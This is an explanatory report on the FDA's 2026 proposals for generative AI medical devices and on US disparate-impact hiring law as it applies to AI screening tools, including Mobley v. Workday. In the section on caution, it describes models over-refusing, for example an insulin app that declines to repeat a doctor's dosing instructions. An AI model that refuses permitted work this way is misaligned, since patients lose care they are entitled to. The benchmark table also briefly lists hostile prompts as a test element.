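On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper on how it might regulate such devices. The agency states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and sets no expectations about evidence. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

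Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many people had expected draft guidance instead. The law firm recalls that the FDA followed its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later, though companies had change control plans approved from 2020. At a similar pace now, device makers would be learning from individual clearances such as UpDoc's for some time. Europe is also slow, as the AI Act's high-risk duties for medical devices start only in August 2028.

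The paper proposes judging the risk of each software function by how independently it acts and by how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information without directing anyone, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, gives some of the agency's examples of low and high risk. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital and advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin are both high risk, although they only provide information. Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. An instruction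 is still an instruction if it includes "talk to your doctor". Conversations are harder to classify because a chat can begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do.

UpDoc gives patients instructions about long-acting insulin, so it would probably rank high on the consequence axis, yet it reached the market without a clinical study. That ranking is consistent with the lack of a study if the clinician's plan and the fixed calculation remove most of the danger. Covington points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each region of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device.

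In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group whose members include device makers and model developers, asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It worries that a grid with sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It also objects to treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering this because patients may be less able than clinicians to tell when an output is wrong. The Chamber's objection is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a later appointment, since the patient will see a doctor before any treatment. The FDA's reasoning seems stronger for advice that a patient follows at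 home without seeing a doctor first.

### Ten things to benchmark

The FDA borrows its approach to testing from the way medicine assesses doctors. A test set can't cover everything people might type into a chatbot, just as an exam can't cover every patient a doctor will meet, so the agency suggests testing a range of competencies and then checking the device in more realistic conditions.

The tests apply to the finished device as people will use it, "not the foundation model standing alone" ("foundation model" is the FDA's term for a general-purpose model). The model developer's medical benchmark scores therefore can't replace the product maker's own tests.

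Innolitics lists the ten proposed elements. A maker would use those that suit the device's purpose and risk. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Element | What testers look for | Possible test of an insulin app |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | Slow reactions as a case worsens, false reassurance, too little or too much escalation | The patient feels shaky, then sounds confused three messages later |
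| Staying within scope | Hostile prompts, emotional pressure, drift in long chats, over-refusal | The patient asks about a child's insulin, then about tonight's own dose |
| Calibration and deferring to clinicians | False confidence about disputed or outdated evidence | The patient asks about a supplement on which studies disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | Errors on guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients | The patient mentions starting steroid tablets |
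| Gathering information | Missing follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | "My sugar is high", with no number or time |
| Quantities | Wrong units, implausible values, errors in doses based on weight or kidney function | A reading of 7.2 when the app expects a number near 130 |
| Communication | Unclear or coercive wording, encouraging too much trust | Patients repeat the instruction in their own words |
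| Robustness | Different answers to repeated or reworded inputs | The same three readings, phrased in five ways |
| Subgroup performance | Worse results for some ages, accents or reading levels | Recording errors counted separately by accent |
| Acting as an agent | Unsafe plans, unnoticed tool errors, missing human checks | The glucose meter sends yesterday's data |

Product makers would set the pass marks before running the tests, and the people judging the answers should be independent of both the maker and the model's developer. The judge may be a language model if it is equally independent. If an insulin app runs on one developer's model, another model from that developer presumably couldn't grade the app's answers. A model may have seen the answers to public test sets in training, and the cases in those sets may not resemble real patients.

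The Chamber dislikes the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability, and asks for tests tied to particular tasks. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the FDA would choose the elements of competency by intended use anyway. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises the more basic problem that pass marks should follow from a specification of what the device must do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product that accepts almost any input.

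### When caution counts as failure

A tool that sends every worried person to hospital would fail under the FDA's proposal, even though it would never miss an emergency. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of needless escalation as unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and, over time, loss of trust, which may lead a patient who has made three needless trips to hospital to ignore the fourth warning.

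Suppose 1,000 people describe their symptoms, and 50 of them need emergency care. One tool sends everybody to hospital, so it misses no emergencies but makes 950 needless referrals. Another misses 2 emergencies and makes 60 needless referrals. A test that counts only missed emergencies ranks the first tool higher, although hardly any clinic would want it. The FDA hasn't proposed how to weigh one kind of error against the other, and the right weighting depends on the setting. The Chamber also wants the harms from both kinds of error counted.

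UpDoc's lock errs on the side of caution. Read literally, its rule would stop the app for a patient who reports a blocked nose if the clinician's plan doesn't mention that symptom. This is a defensible way to avoid raising insulin in someone who is ill, but a reviewer using the new elements might reasonably ask how many of the locks were necessary.

Over-refusal also counts against a device, and it may result from how the developer trained the underlying model. If the developer trains the model to avoid questions about drug doses because anonymous users might misuse the answers, an insulin app built on it may refuse to repeat the dosing instructions from a patient's own doctor. The product maker can sometimes fix this with a system prompt, but it has to count refusals on messages from its own patients to know whether the fix worked.

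### Five ways to check a device in clinical conditions

Good benchmark results don't show how a device will work in a clinic, so the FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. The five methods rise in rigour and in how far they expose patients to the device:

- *Retrospective evaluation.* The maker runs the device on records of real past patients, adding synthetic cases where records are scarce.
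- *Shadow deployment.* The device works alongside a real clinic and logs its outputs, but nobody treating the patients sees them.
- *Standardised patients.* Trained actors present set cases to the device, as they do in medical school exams.
- *Clinician adjudication.* Clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the device.
- *Prospective study.* Patients use the device and researchers follow what happens to them, in some studies with random assignment.

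Not every device would need a prospective study. Where a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a "median clinician". A device could outperform the median clinician and still fall short of the panel, because a panel that has time to confer will usually catch things that a typical doctor misses at the end of a shift.

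Lenz regards benchmarking and clinical confirmation as new names for verification and validation, which device makers have long had to do. Lenz expects sample sizes to be the hard part, and the FDA has asked for advice on them. By a statistical rule of thumb, a device that makes no dangerous errors in 300 shadow cases could still have a true rate of dangerous errors of about 1 in 100, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a dangerous error. An insulin app with a million conversations a year would make a thousand dangerous errors a year at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

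### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the original benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for gradual decline in performance.

Innolitics, which has a commercial interest in the issue, thinks the focus on monitoring is the most important idea in the paper. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring, it says, keeps working as models and patients change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, also welcomed this focus when she spoke to MedTech Dive, but her reason was that current standards are too loose, and she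 didn't suggest relaxing the checks before sale.

How well monitoring can replace premarket testing depends on how often errors occur. Suppose clinicians review 200 conversations a month, and 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. They have an 18% chance of seeing at least one such error in the first month. The cumulative chance passes 50% only in the fourth month, by the end of which an app with 100,000 conversations a month has made about 400 dangerous errors. If the error rate were 1 in 20, the reviewers would almost certainly notice within weeks. Monitoring is therefore a good substitute for premarket testing when failures are frequent and mild, but a poor one when they are rare and severe, unless software can screen every conversation for warning signs. The FDA has asked about using "machine-based supervisory agents" for some of this monitoring.

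Lenz cites earlier FDA guidance under which data gathered after sale could fill gaps in the evidence for a device's effectiveness, but says the agency has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. She adds that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

### Master files for foundation models

Device makers, like banks, often know little about how a developer trained the model they buy. The FDA proposes to adapt its existing master file arrangement, which would let the developer share confidential details with the agency without revealing them to the device maker. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this with the agency's drug reviews, where the maker of a gel capsule can show its recipe to the regulator and keep it secret from the drug company.

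In the version for AI, a developer would voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file on its model. According to Innolitics, the agency would like the file to include the model's architecture, the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare, benchmark results by subgroup, the model's guardrails and a commitment to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then cite the file in its own application. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) stresses that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective.

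A master file helps the regulator more than the product maker. If a file shows that the model handles some dialects badly, the FDA can ask the maker about dialects, but the maker can't design a test around a weakness it hasn't seen. Model developers could share the important parts of the file with product makers under contract, which would probably improve safety more than the file itself.

The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a small market for a company that sells one model to everyone, and a promise to announce updates would restrict how it runs the rest of its business. Innolitics hopes that developers will see a file as a selling point. That may happen if hospitals start to ask for one, or if the FDA reviews devices faster when a file exists, but the agency has so far not promised faster review.

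### When the developer updates the model

A developer can change its language model after a medical device built on it has been cleared. US law already covers changes to devices in general. The UpDoc letter includes the standard warning that a company needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an approved change plan covers it. Selling the changed device without a required clearance is illegal. But a company has to know about a change to follow this rule, and the model's developer may not announce an update.

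For model updates, the FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the device maker's quality records to approval before the update takes effect. It also asks how makers should detect updates. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls. A contract can require the developer to give notice. The maker can also ask for version pinning, which keeps its product on one fixed version of the model. Pinning delays the change, but developers eventually retire old versions, so the arrangement should include enough notice to test the replacement.

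Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose the maker of the insulin app replays 500 saved conversations, and the number of wrongly recorded readings rises from 3 to 9 overnight. The rise could be chance, so the maker should examine each error and replay several thousand more conversations before deciding. UpDoc's requirement that software pass every automated test suits a dosing formula, whose output should never vary. But a language model may word its reply differently each time, so its tests should check the recorded glucose value and ignore the wording.

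### Who should answer for errors

The FDA had received more than 500 comments when RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its article *GenAI*. The comment period ended on 19 October. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the makers of these tools are best placed to evaluate them.

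That argument is a good reason not to make a family doctor audit a language model, but it doesn't settle how to divide the work between the product maker and the developer. Only the developer can explain why a new version behaves differently. The FDA's proposal puts the duty on the product maker and leaves the developer's help voluntary, so makers will probably need contracts to get anything from developers that the agency can't demand.

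Some patient advocates are more worried about products that the FDA doesn't review. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not their makers market them for health.

### Different advice for different patients

Subgroup performance is one of the ten elements because language models have given different medical advice to people with identical symptoms. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest demonstration. It tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case had 32 versions with the same clinical details, one with no personal description and 31 that labelled the patient by race, income, housing, sexuality or similar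 traits. The models answered questions about every version, producing more than 1.7 million outputs.

Labeling a patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ made the models more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. Patients labeled as having high incomes got more recommendations for advanced scans such as CT and MRI, while those labeled as having low or middle incomes were more often recommended basic tests or none.

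With so many outputs, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of an effect matters more than its p-value. A sixfold difference is large. Some differences may be reasonable, since a doctor should consider where a homeless patient will sleep after discharge. Giving richer people more scans is much harder to justify medically.

This was a counterfactual test, like the one FinTrust applied to loans. It shows that a label alters the advice, but it doesn't measure subgroup performance in the FDA's sense, which is how often the device is right for each group. An insulin app might give the same advice whatever the label and still misinterpret speech twice as often for patients with a strong accent as for others. A patient's writing style can also affect the advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typos, extra spaces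 and uncertain or dramatic language to patients' messages, and found that models became roughly 7 to 9% more likely to tell people to manage the problem themselves.

Those experiments tested models on their own. In 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a finished consumer product in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 960 responses. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study could have missed a gap that matters to patients. With 960 responses split evenly between two groups, the margin of error on a difference can be about six percentage points. The product also recommended too little urgency in 52% of the true emergencies, so equal treatment across groups would not be enough to make it safe.

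### Health uses outside device review

The FDA reviews software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device, which depends mainly on its intended use. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally covered, while software for scheduling, billing and general wellness information usually isn't. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative AI feature in 2024 that turns users' data into wellness suggestions, and said it didn't need to submit the feature for review. People also ask general chatbots about chest pain, but these chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit.

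Some software for clinicians is exempt too, because in 2016 Congress excluded certain decision support tools from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a tool must work from ordinary medical information and not analyse scans or signals such as heart traces. It must support a clinician's judgement without replacing it, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently. In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on these tools and relaxed one point. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against an otherwise exempt tool merely for recommending a single option when only one is clinically appropriate.

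A tool that lists treatment options for a doctor, with the guideline passages behind each, could be exempt from medical device review. An insulin app can't use this exemption because its users are patients. The exemption requires that the doctor be able to check the basis for each recommendation independently. This is hard to satisfy with a language model, whose explanation may not reflect what produced its answer. The doctor can instead check the guideline and the patient's record herself, if she has time.

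Arnold & Porter notes that the discussion paper leaves this policy unchanged. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" and that many companies are staying with administrative uses until the agency clarifies what it wants. But a billing assistant becomes a device if its maker starts advertising it as a way to adjust insulin, even if its code stays the same.

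## Hiring rules on selection rates and job-relatedness

A US employer can break the law with a hiring test that treats every applicant the same way. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, and neither had much to do with how well people did the work. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, forbids such requirements even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate. Congress added this rule, known as disparate impact, to the statute in 1991. An employer that uses the CV tool therefore has to check whether it rejects some groups at a higher rate than others. The CFPB removed this duty from federal credit rules in July.

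In a disparate-impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice, such as screening with the CV tool, causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective practice that does less harm and that the employer refuses to adopt.

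### How large a gap counts

The statute doesn't define how big a disparity must be. In 1978, four federal bodies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which introduced the four-fifths rule and its 0.8 threshold.

Courts often use a significance test instead, which asks how easily chance could have produced the gap. The usual version for two groups is:

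z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the overall pass rate. A z above about 1.96 means that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if the tool's true pass rate were the same for both groups. The Supreme Court used roughly the same standard in 1977, when it treated gaps of more than "two or three standard deviations" as suspicious.

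The two tests can give opposite answers, as these invented results show:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who pass | 30 of 60 (50%) | 50,000 of 100,000 (50%) |
| Women who pass | 7 of 20 (35%) | 48,000 of 100,000 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| z | 1.2 | 8.9 |
| Four-fifths rule | Adverse impact | No adverse impact |
| Significance test | Could be chance | Almost certainly not chance |

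At the small employer, one more successful woman would have raised the ratio to 0.80 and met the rule. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 39 points in favour of men to 9 points in favour of women, so the employer knows very little about its tool. With the same pass rates and about 230 applicants instead of 80, the gap would be statistically significant. At the large employer, there is no real doubt that the tool favours men, but the gap is only two percentage points, which still amounts to 2,000 of 100,000 women.

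Under the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a ratio above 0.8 may count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. This is sensible, but it makes "passes the four-fifths rule" a weaker claim than it sounds. A vendor that reports an impact ratio should also give the number of applicants and the confidence interval.

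The ratio also depends on the cut-off, which the employer usually chooses. Suppose men's and women's scores from the CV tool follow bell curves of the same shape, but the women's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. With the same tool and applicants, an employer with a low cut-off might pass 90% of men and 84% of women, a ratio of 0.93, while one with a high cut-off might pass 10% of men and 5.7% of women, a ratio of 0.57. A vendor therefore can't promise a particular ratio without knowing how its customers will use the scores, and the developer of the underlying model knows even less about that use.

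The second employer can't fix its ratio by setting a lower cut-off for women, because the 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also can't rely on a later stage to balance the results, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result doesn't excuse a discriminatory earlier step. It can look for a different version of the tool or show that the current one measures something the job requires.

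### Evidence that a tool measures the job

The Guidelines accept three kinds of this evidence, which they call validation. *Criterion-related validity* means test scores correlate with a measure of job performance. *Content validity* means the test is a sample of the work, such as a typing test for a typist. *Construct validity* means the test measures a trait that matters for the job, such as attention to detail.

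A criterion-related study is the most natural choice for the CV tool. The vendor could score the old CVs of 250 warehouse supervisors and compare the scores with their performance ratings after a year. Under the Guidelines, the relationship should generally be statistically significant at the 5% level. A modest correlation of 0.25 easily meets that standard with 250 people, but with 30 people the correlation would have to reach about 0.36. The study leaves out applicants the employer rejected, which narrows the range of scores and tends to make the relationship look weaker than it is. Performance ratings can also be biased, in which case the tool will predict the bias along with performance.

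An employer can rely on a vendor's study if the job in the study is close enough to its own, but not on a test's reputation or its publisher's marketing. A general-purpose model's scores on public benchmarks would be very weak evidence under this rule, because they don't show that the model can tell a good warehouse supervisor from a bad one. A study of the CV tool also applies only to the prompt and model version it tested, so a vendor that replaces the model should at least rescore the same 250 CVs and check whether the correlation holds.

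Industrial psychologists, who design and check these studies, want to keep the Guidelines. Their professional society warns in a policy brief (SIOP, 2025) that without a common framework, each manager can define "merit" differently. The brief cites 85 years of research as evidence that well-designed, validated selection can raise productivity by 20 to 50%. Psychologists who sell validation have an interest in that figure, and because it comes from selection methods in general, it is not evidence about language models. The basic argument still seems right, because an employer that has never checked whether a tool's scores predict performance has no good reason to pay for the tool, whatever the law requires.

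### The Justice Department's case against the Guidelines

The EEOC had already stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims when, on 4 June 2026, it issued an enforcement plan that put intentional discrimination first, the National Law Review reported. Five days later, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, gave the commission a constitutional argument for going further. Its formal opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), answers a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas.

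The lawyers argue that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal results. They reason that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so an employer liable for unequal results alone will be tempted to balance its workforce by race. Their main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination. The government may not order employers to choose people by race, so the lawyers conclude that it may not use the threat of liability to pressure them into doing so.

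The Office of Legal Counsel does not conclude that disparate impact has to disappear. It treats unequal results as a way to detect hidden intent and narrows each step of a case to match:

- *Business necessity.* Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are "presumptively job-related". Only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
- *Causation.* The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, from the first court filing onwards.
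- *Alternatives.* The applicant must identify another practice that does less harm and serves the employer equally well, including on cost.

Suppose the CV tool deducts points for career gaps, and women have more of them. On the traditional reading, the employer needs evidence that people with career gaps do worse in this job. On the new reading, it could probably defend the deduction by arguing that recent experience keeps skills fresh. It might still have trouble at the third step, because changing a line in a prompt is easy. If a version without the deduction predicted performance equally well, even the Justice Department's lawyers would regard a refusal to switch as a sign that the employer probably intended to discriminate.

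Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on 1 July, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They point out that Title VII has from the start forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is language about effects. They also object that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and passes over the majority's way of reconciling the two kinds of discrimination. They say the opinion identifies no evidence that disparate-impact rules push employers to choose by race.

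The former officials seem to have the stronger argument on the text. Congress wrote that the employer must "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, and a presumption in the employer's favour is hard to reconcile with that word. The New Haven case also shows that the law already punished employers who overreacted to a statistical gap. The Justice Department's lawyers are more persuasive about the paperwork. They count 34 items that the Guidelines treat as essential in documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The Guidelines require a study only where there is adverse impact, but an employer has to analyse its results by group to find that out. Few small firms could do all of this without a consultant.

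The former officials also call disparate-impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers. They argue that the opinion gives employers wide latitude to use AI screening tools without validating them against the job. Burrows, the former chair, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that such systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. As with the loan tool, a legal theory based on intent is hard to apply to a preference that a model learned from its training text.

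### The state of the rescission in December 2026

The EEOC planned to finalize its rescission of the Guidelines in November but missed that date. The White House reviews important rules before agencies publish them. Its public list, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, had entries as recent as 4 December 2026 and shows that the EEOC's rescission and a matching one from the Justice Department, both received on 16 October, are still pending. The Guidelines therefore remain in effect in early December. The rescission could still take effect in January 2027, as the EEOC intends, though most final rules can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication.

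The EEOC already withdrew its related guidance on voluntary affirmative action in June and July. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the 1978 Guidelines from its own hiring regulations but still requires federal hiring tests to be job-related and based on a proper job analysis. It made the change through an interim rule and said it would take public comments for 60 days before deciding whether to revise, withdraw or finalise the rule.

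If the Guidelines were rescinded, private employers could still be sued over the CV tool and would be less certain what evidence would satisfy a judge. According to the National Law Review, both the applicant's claim and the employer's defence are in the statute, which the EEOC can't change. The Guidelines supplied an accepted way of proving the defence. Courts may keep using the old validation principles anyway, since those principles draw on decades of research and case law. The EEOC is handling the duty to keep records of selection by race and sex in a separate proposal. An employer that deletes its validation records early could destroy its best evidence.

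### Suits, audits and state rules that remain

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind courts. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that lawyers and labour economists advise employers to keep monitoring their selection statistics, because rejected applicants and state agencies can still sue. State agencies can also apply state law, which may be stricter. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

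New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires the annual bias audit described earlier. The employer must publish the selection rates and impact ratios and notify applicants at least ten business days before using the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating it, although rejected applicants could use that ratio as evidence in a Title VII case.

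For tools that give scores, the city's rules define a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. In the earlier example, the tool's scores for women are lower by 0.3 of a standard deviation. With equal numbers of men and women, about 56% of men and 44% of women score above the median, so the published ratio would be 0.79. The employer that passes only 10% of men would have an actual ratio of 0.57, so an accurate audit could still understate the gap its applicants face. An audit may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which gives a larger sample but obscures differences between jobs.

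Compliance appears to have been poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers without these documents weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace human discretion or weigh heavily in the decision. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so one whose recruiters glance at every CV can conclude that it needs no audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

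California's Civil Rights Council brought automated hiring tools expressly under the state's discrimination law in October 2025. Employers must keep the data from these tools for four years. The rules don't require an audit, but courts may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that did no testing will find it harder to defend itself, and one that found a large gap in selection rates and ignored it may be in an even worse position.

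California's rules give a vendor less to put on a compliance form than New York's fixed calculation does, but they reward more useful work, such as testing at customers' real cut-offs or comparing several versions of the tool. From January 2027, separate rules from California's privacy agency are due to require companies that use automated technology for hiring decisions to give notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

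### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Discrimination law mostly regulates employers, and a software vendor is usually not the applicant's employer. The main case on whether a vendor can still be liable is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied.

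In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled on several theories Mobley's lawyers had offered for why Workday should be liable for this. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it finds workers for employers. She let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be the employers' agent. Title VII's definition of an employer includes its agents, and Mobley had alleged that employers handed over to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. Workday argued that it only supplied a tool, but the judge answered that its software was allegedly taking part in the decision and not merely applying the employer's criteria by rote. Exempting software from rules that apply to human decision-makers, she wrote, "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

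In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged forty and over can join. Workday had told the court that customers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. The decision was preliminary, and Workday can ask the judge to break up the group later.

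The case survived further challenges in 2026. Mealey's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that a March ruling let disparate-impact claims go forward and gave the plaintiffs, now four people, a chance to repair some of their disability and California-law claims. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that on 27 May the judge suggested California law did apply. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that a later ruling gave Workday part of what it asked for. The law firm concludes that a defendant can get new claims struck out if they exceed what the judge permitted the plaintiffs to add.

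These rulings allow the plaintiffs to try to prove that Workday is an agent and that its tools discriminate, but they don't decide either question. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't directly block the plaintiffs, because it doesn't bind the judge and expressly does not address age discrimination. It may still help Workday argue for a lenient reading of business necessity on the race claims.

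### Whether applicants can see the vendor's bias tests

The plaintiffs need data to prove their case. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided what Workday has to hand over. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes three main decisions.

Workday can keep its internal bias tests secret under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The company told the court that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were done for legal advice and not for any business purpose, and that it hadn't sent the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by telling customers in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The judge held that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit wasn't enough to waive the privilege.

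Workday also doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant data. Under its contracts, each customer owns its own content, so Workday has no right to obtain the data on demand (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to resolve the issue together.

The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government on the race and sex of its workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports could show whether it knew of possible disparities. The reports are a crude substitute for what the plaintiffs wanted, because they count employees by job category and leave out rejected applicants. But the court noted that even imperfect statistics have some value as evidence of disparate impact.

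PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's article, reports that the order required Workday to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits, but Maatman and colleagues describe the test data itself as privileged. The difference matters to vendors because privilege normally protects what a client and its lawyers do with facts and does not extend to business records that already existed.

Law firms have advised companies to run bias tests through their lawyers, and the order makes that advice more attractive. But a vendor that keeps its tests secret can't easily show them to a judge as proof of good behaviour, which would help it under California's rules. It can't use secret results for New York's audit either, and its customers can't use them to choose a cut-off. Many vendors will probably run two sets of tests, one under privilege to find out how much bias there is and another for publication.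 The danger is that the second set will include only tests that the first set showed were safe to publish.

### One step further from the decision

The developer in the running example sells its model to the CV vendor and has no dealings with employers, so *Mobley* does not cover it. The agent theory depends on an employer delegating part of its hiring to the company being held responsible. An employer that buys the CV tool delegates nothing to the developer and may not know its name. The developer didn't choose the job criteria, write the scoring prompt or set the cut-off.

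An applicant's lawyer could answer that the language model reads the CV and produces the recommendation, so the developer's product is more directly involved than the vendor's wrapper around it. That argument would probably be weak under federal law for a general-purpose model. It would be much stronger if the developer sold its own CV-screening agent to employers, because the developer would then be in Workday's position. The argument is also slightly stronger under California's rules, which define an agent as someone who acts for the employer "directly or indirectly" in a function such as screening applicants. No court appears to have applied that definition to a model developer.

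A developer can be drawn into a lawsuit without being liable. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* have sent subpoenas to third parties, and a developer could receive a similar subpoena for its records of fairness tests on hiring tasks. The vendor's contract may also require the developer to share the cost of a lawsuit. A developer that wants product makers to use its test results has to give them the results, which are then unlikely to stay privileged, so it should expect that a court may read them.

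### What audits of CV ranking have found

Because vendors' tests are private, much of the public evidence comes from researchers who give made-up CVs to general-purpose models. Their results differ on which groups the models favour.

In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again, so differences between the CVs cancelled out. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose whichever CV came first 63.5% of the time, so order had roughly twice the effect of sex. When the models rated CVs one at a time, the preference for women almost vanished.

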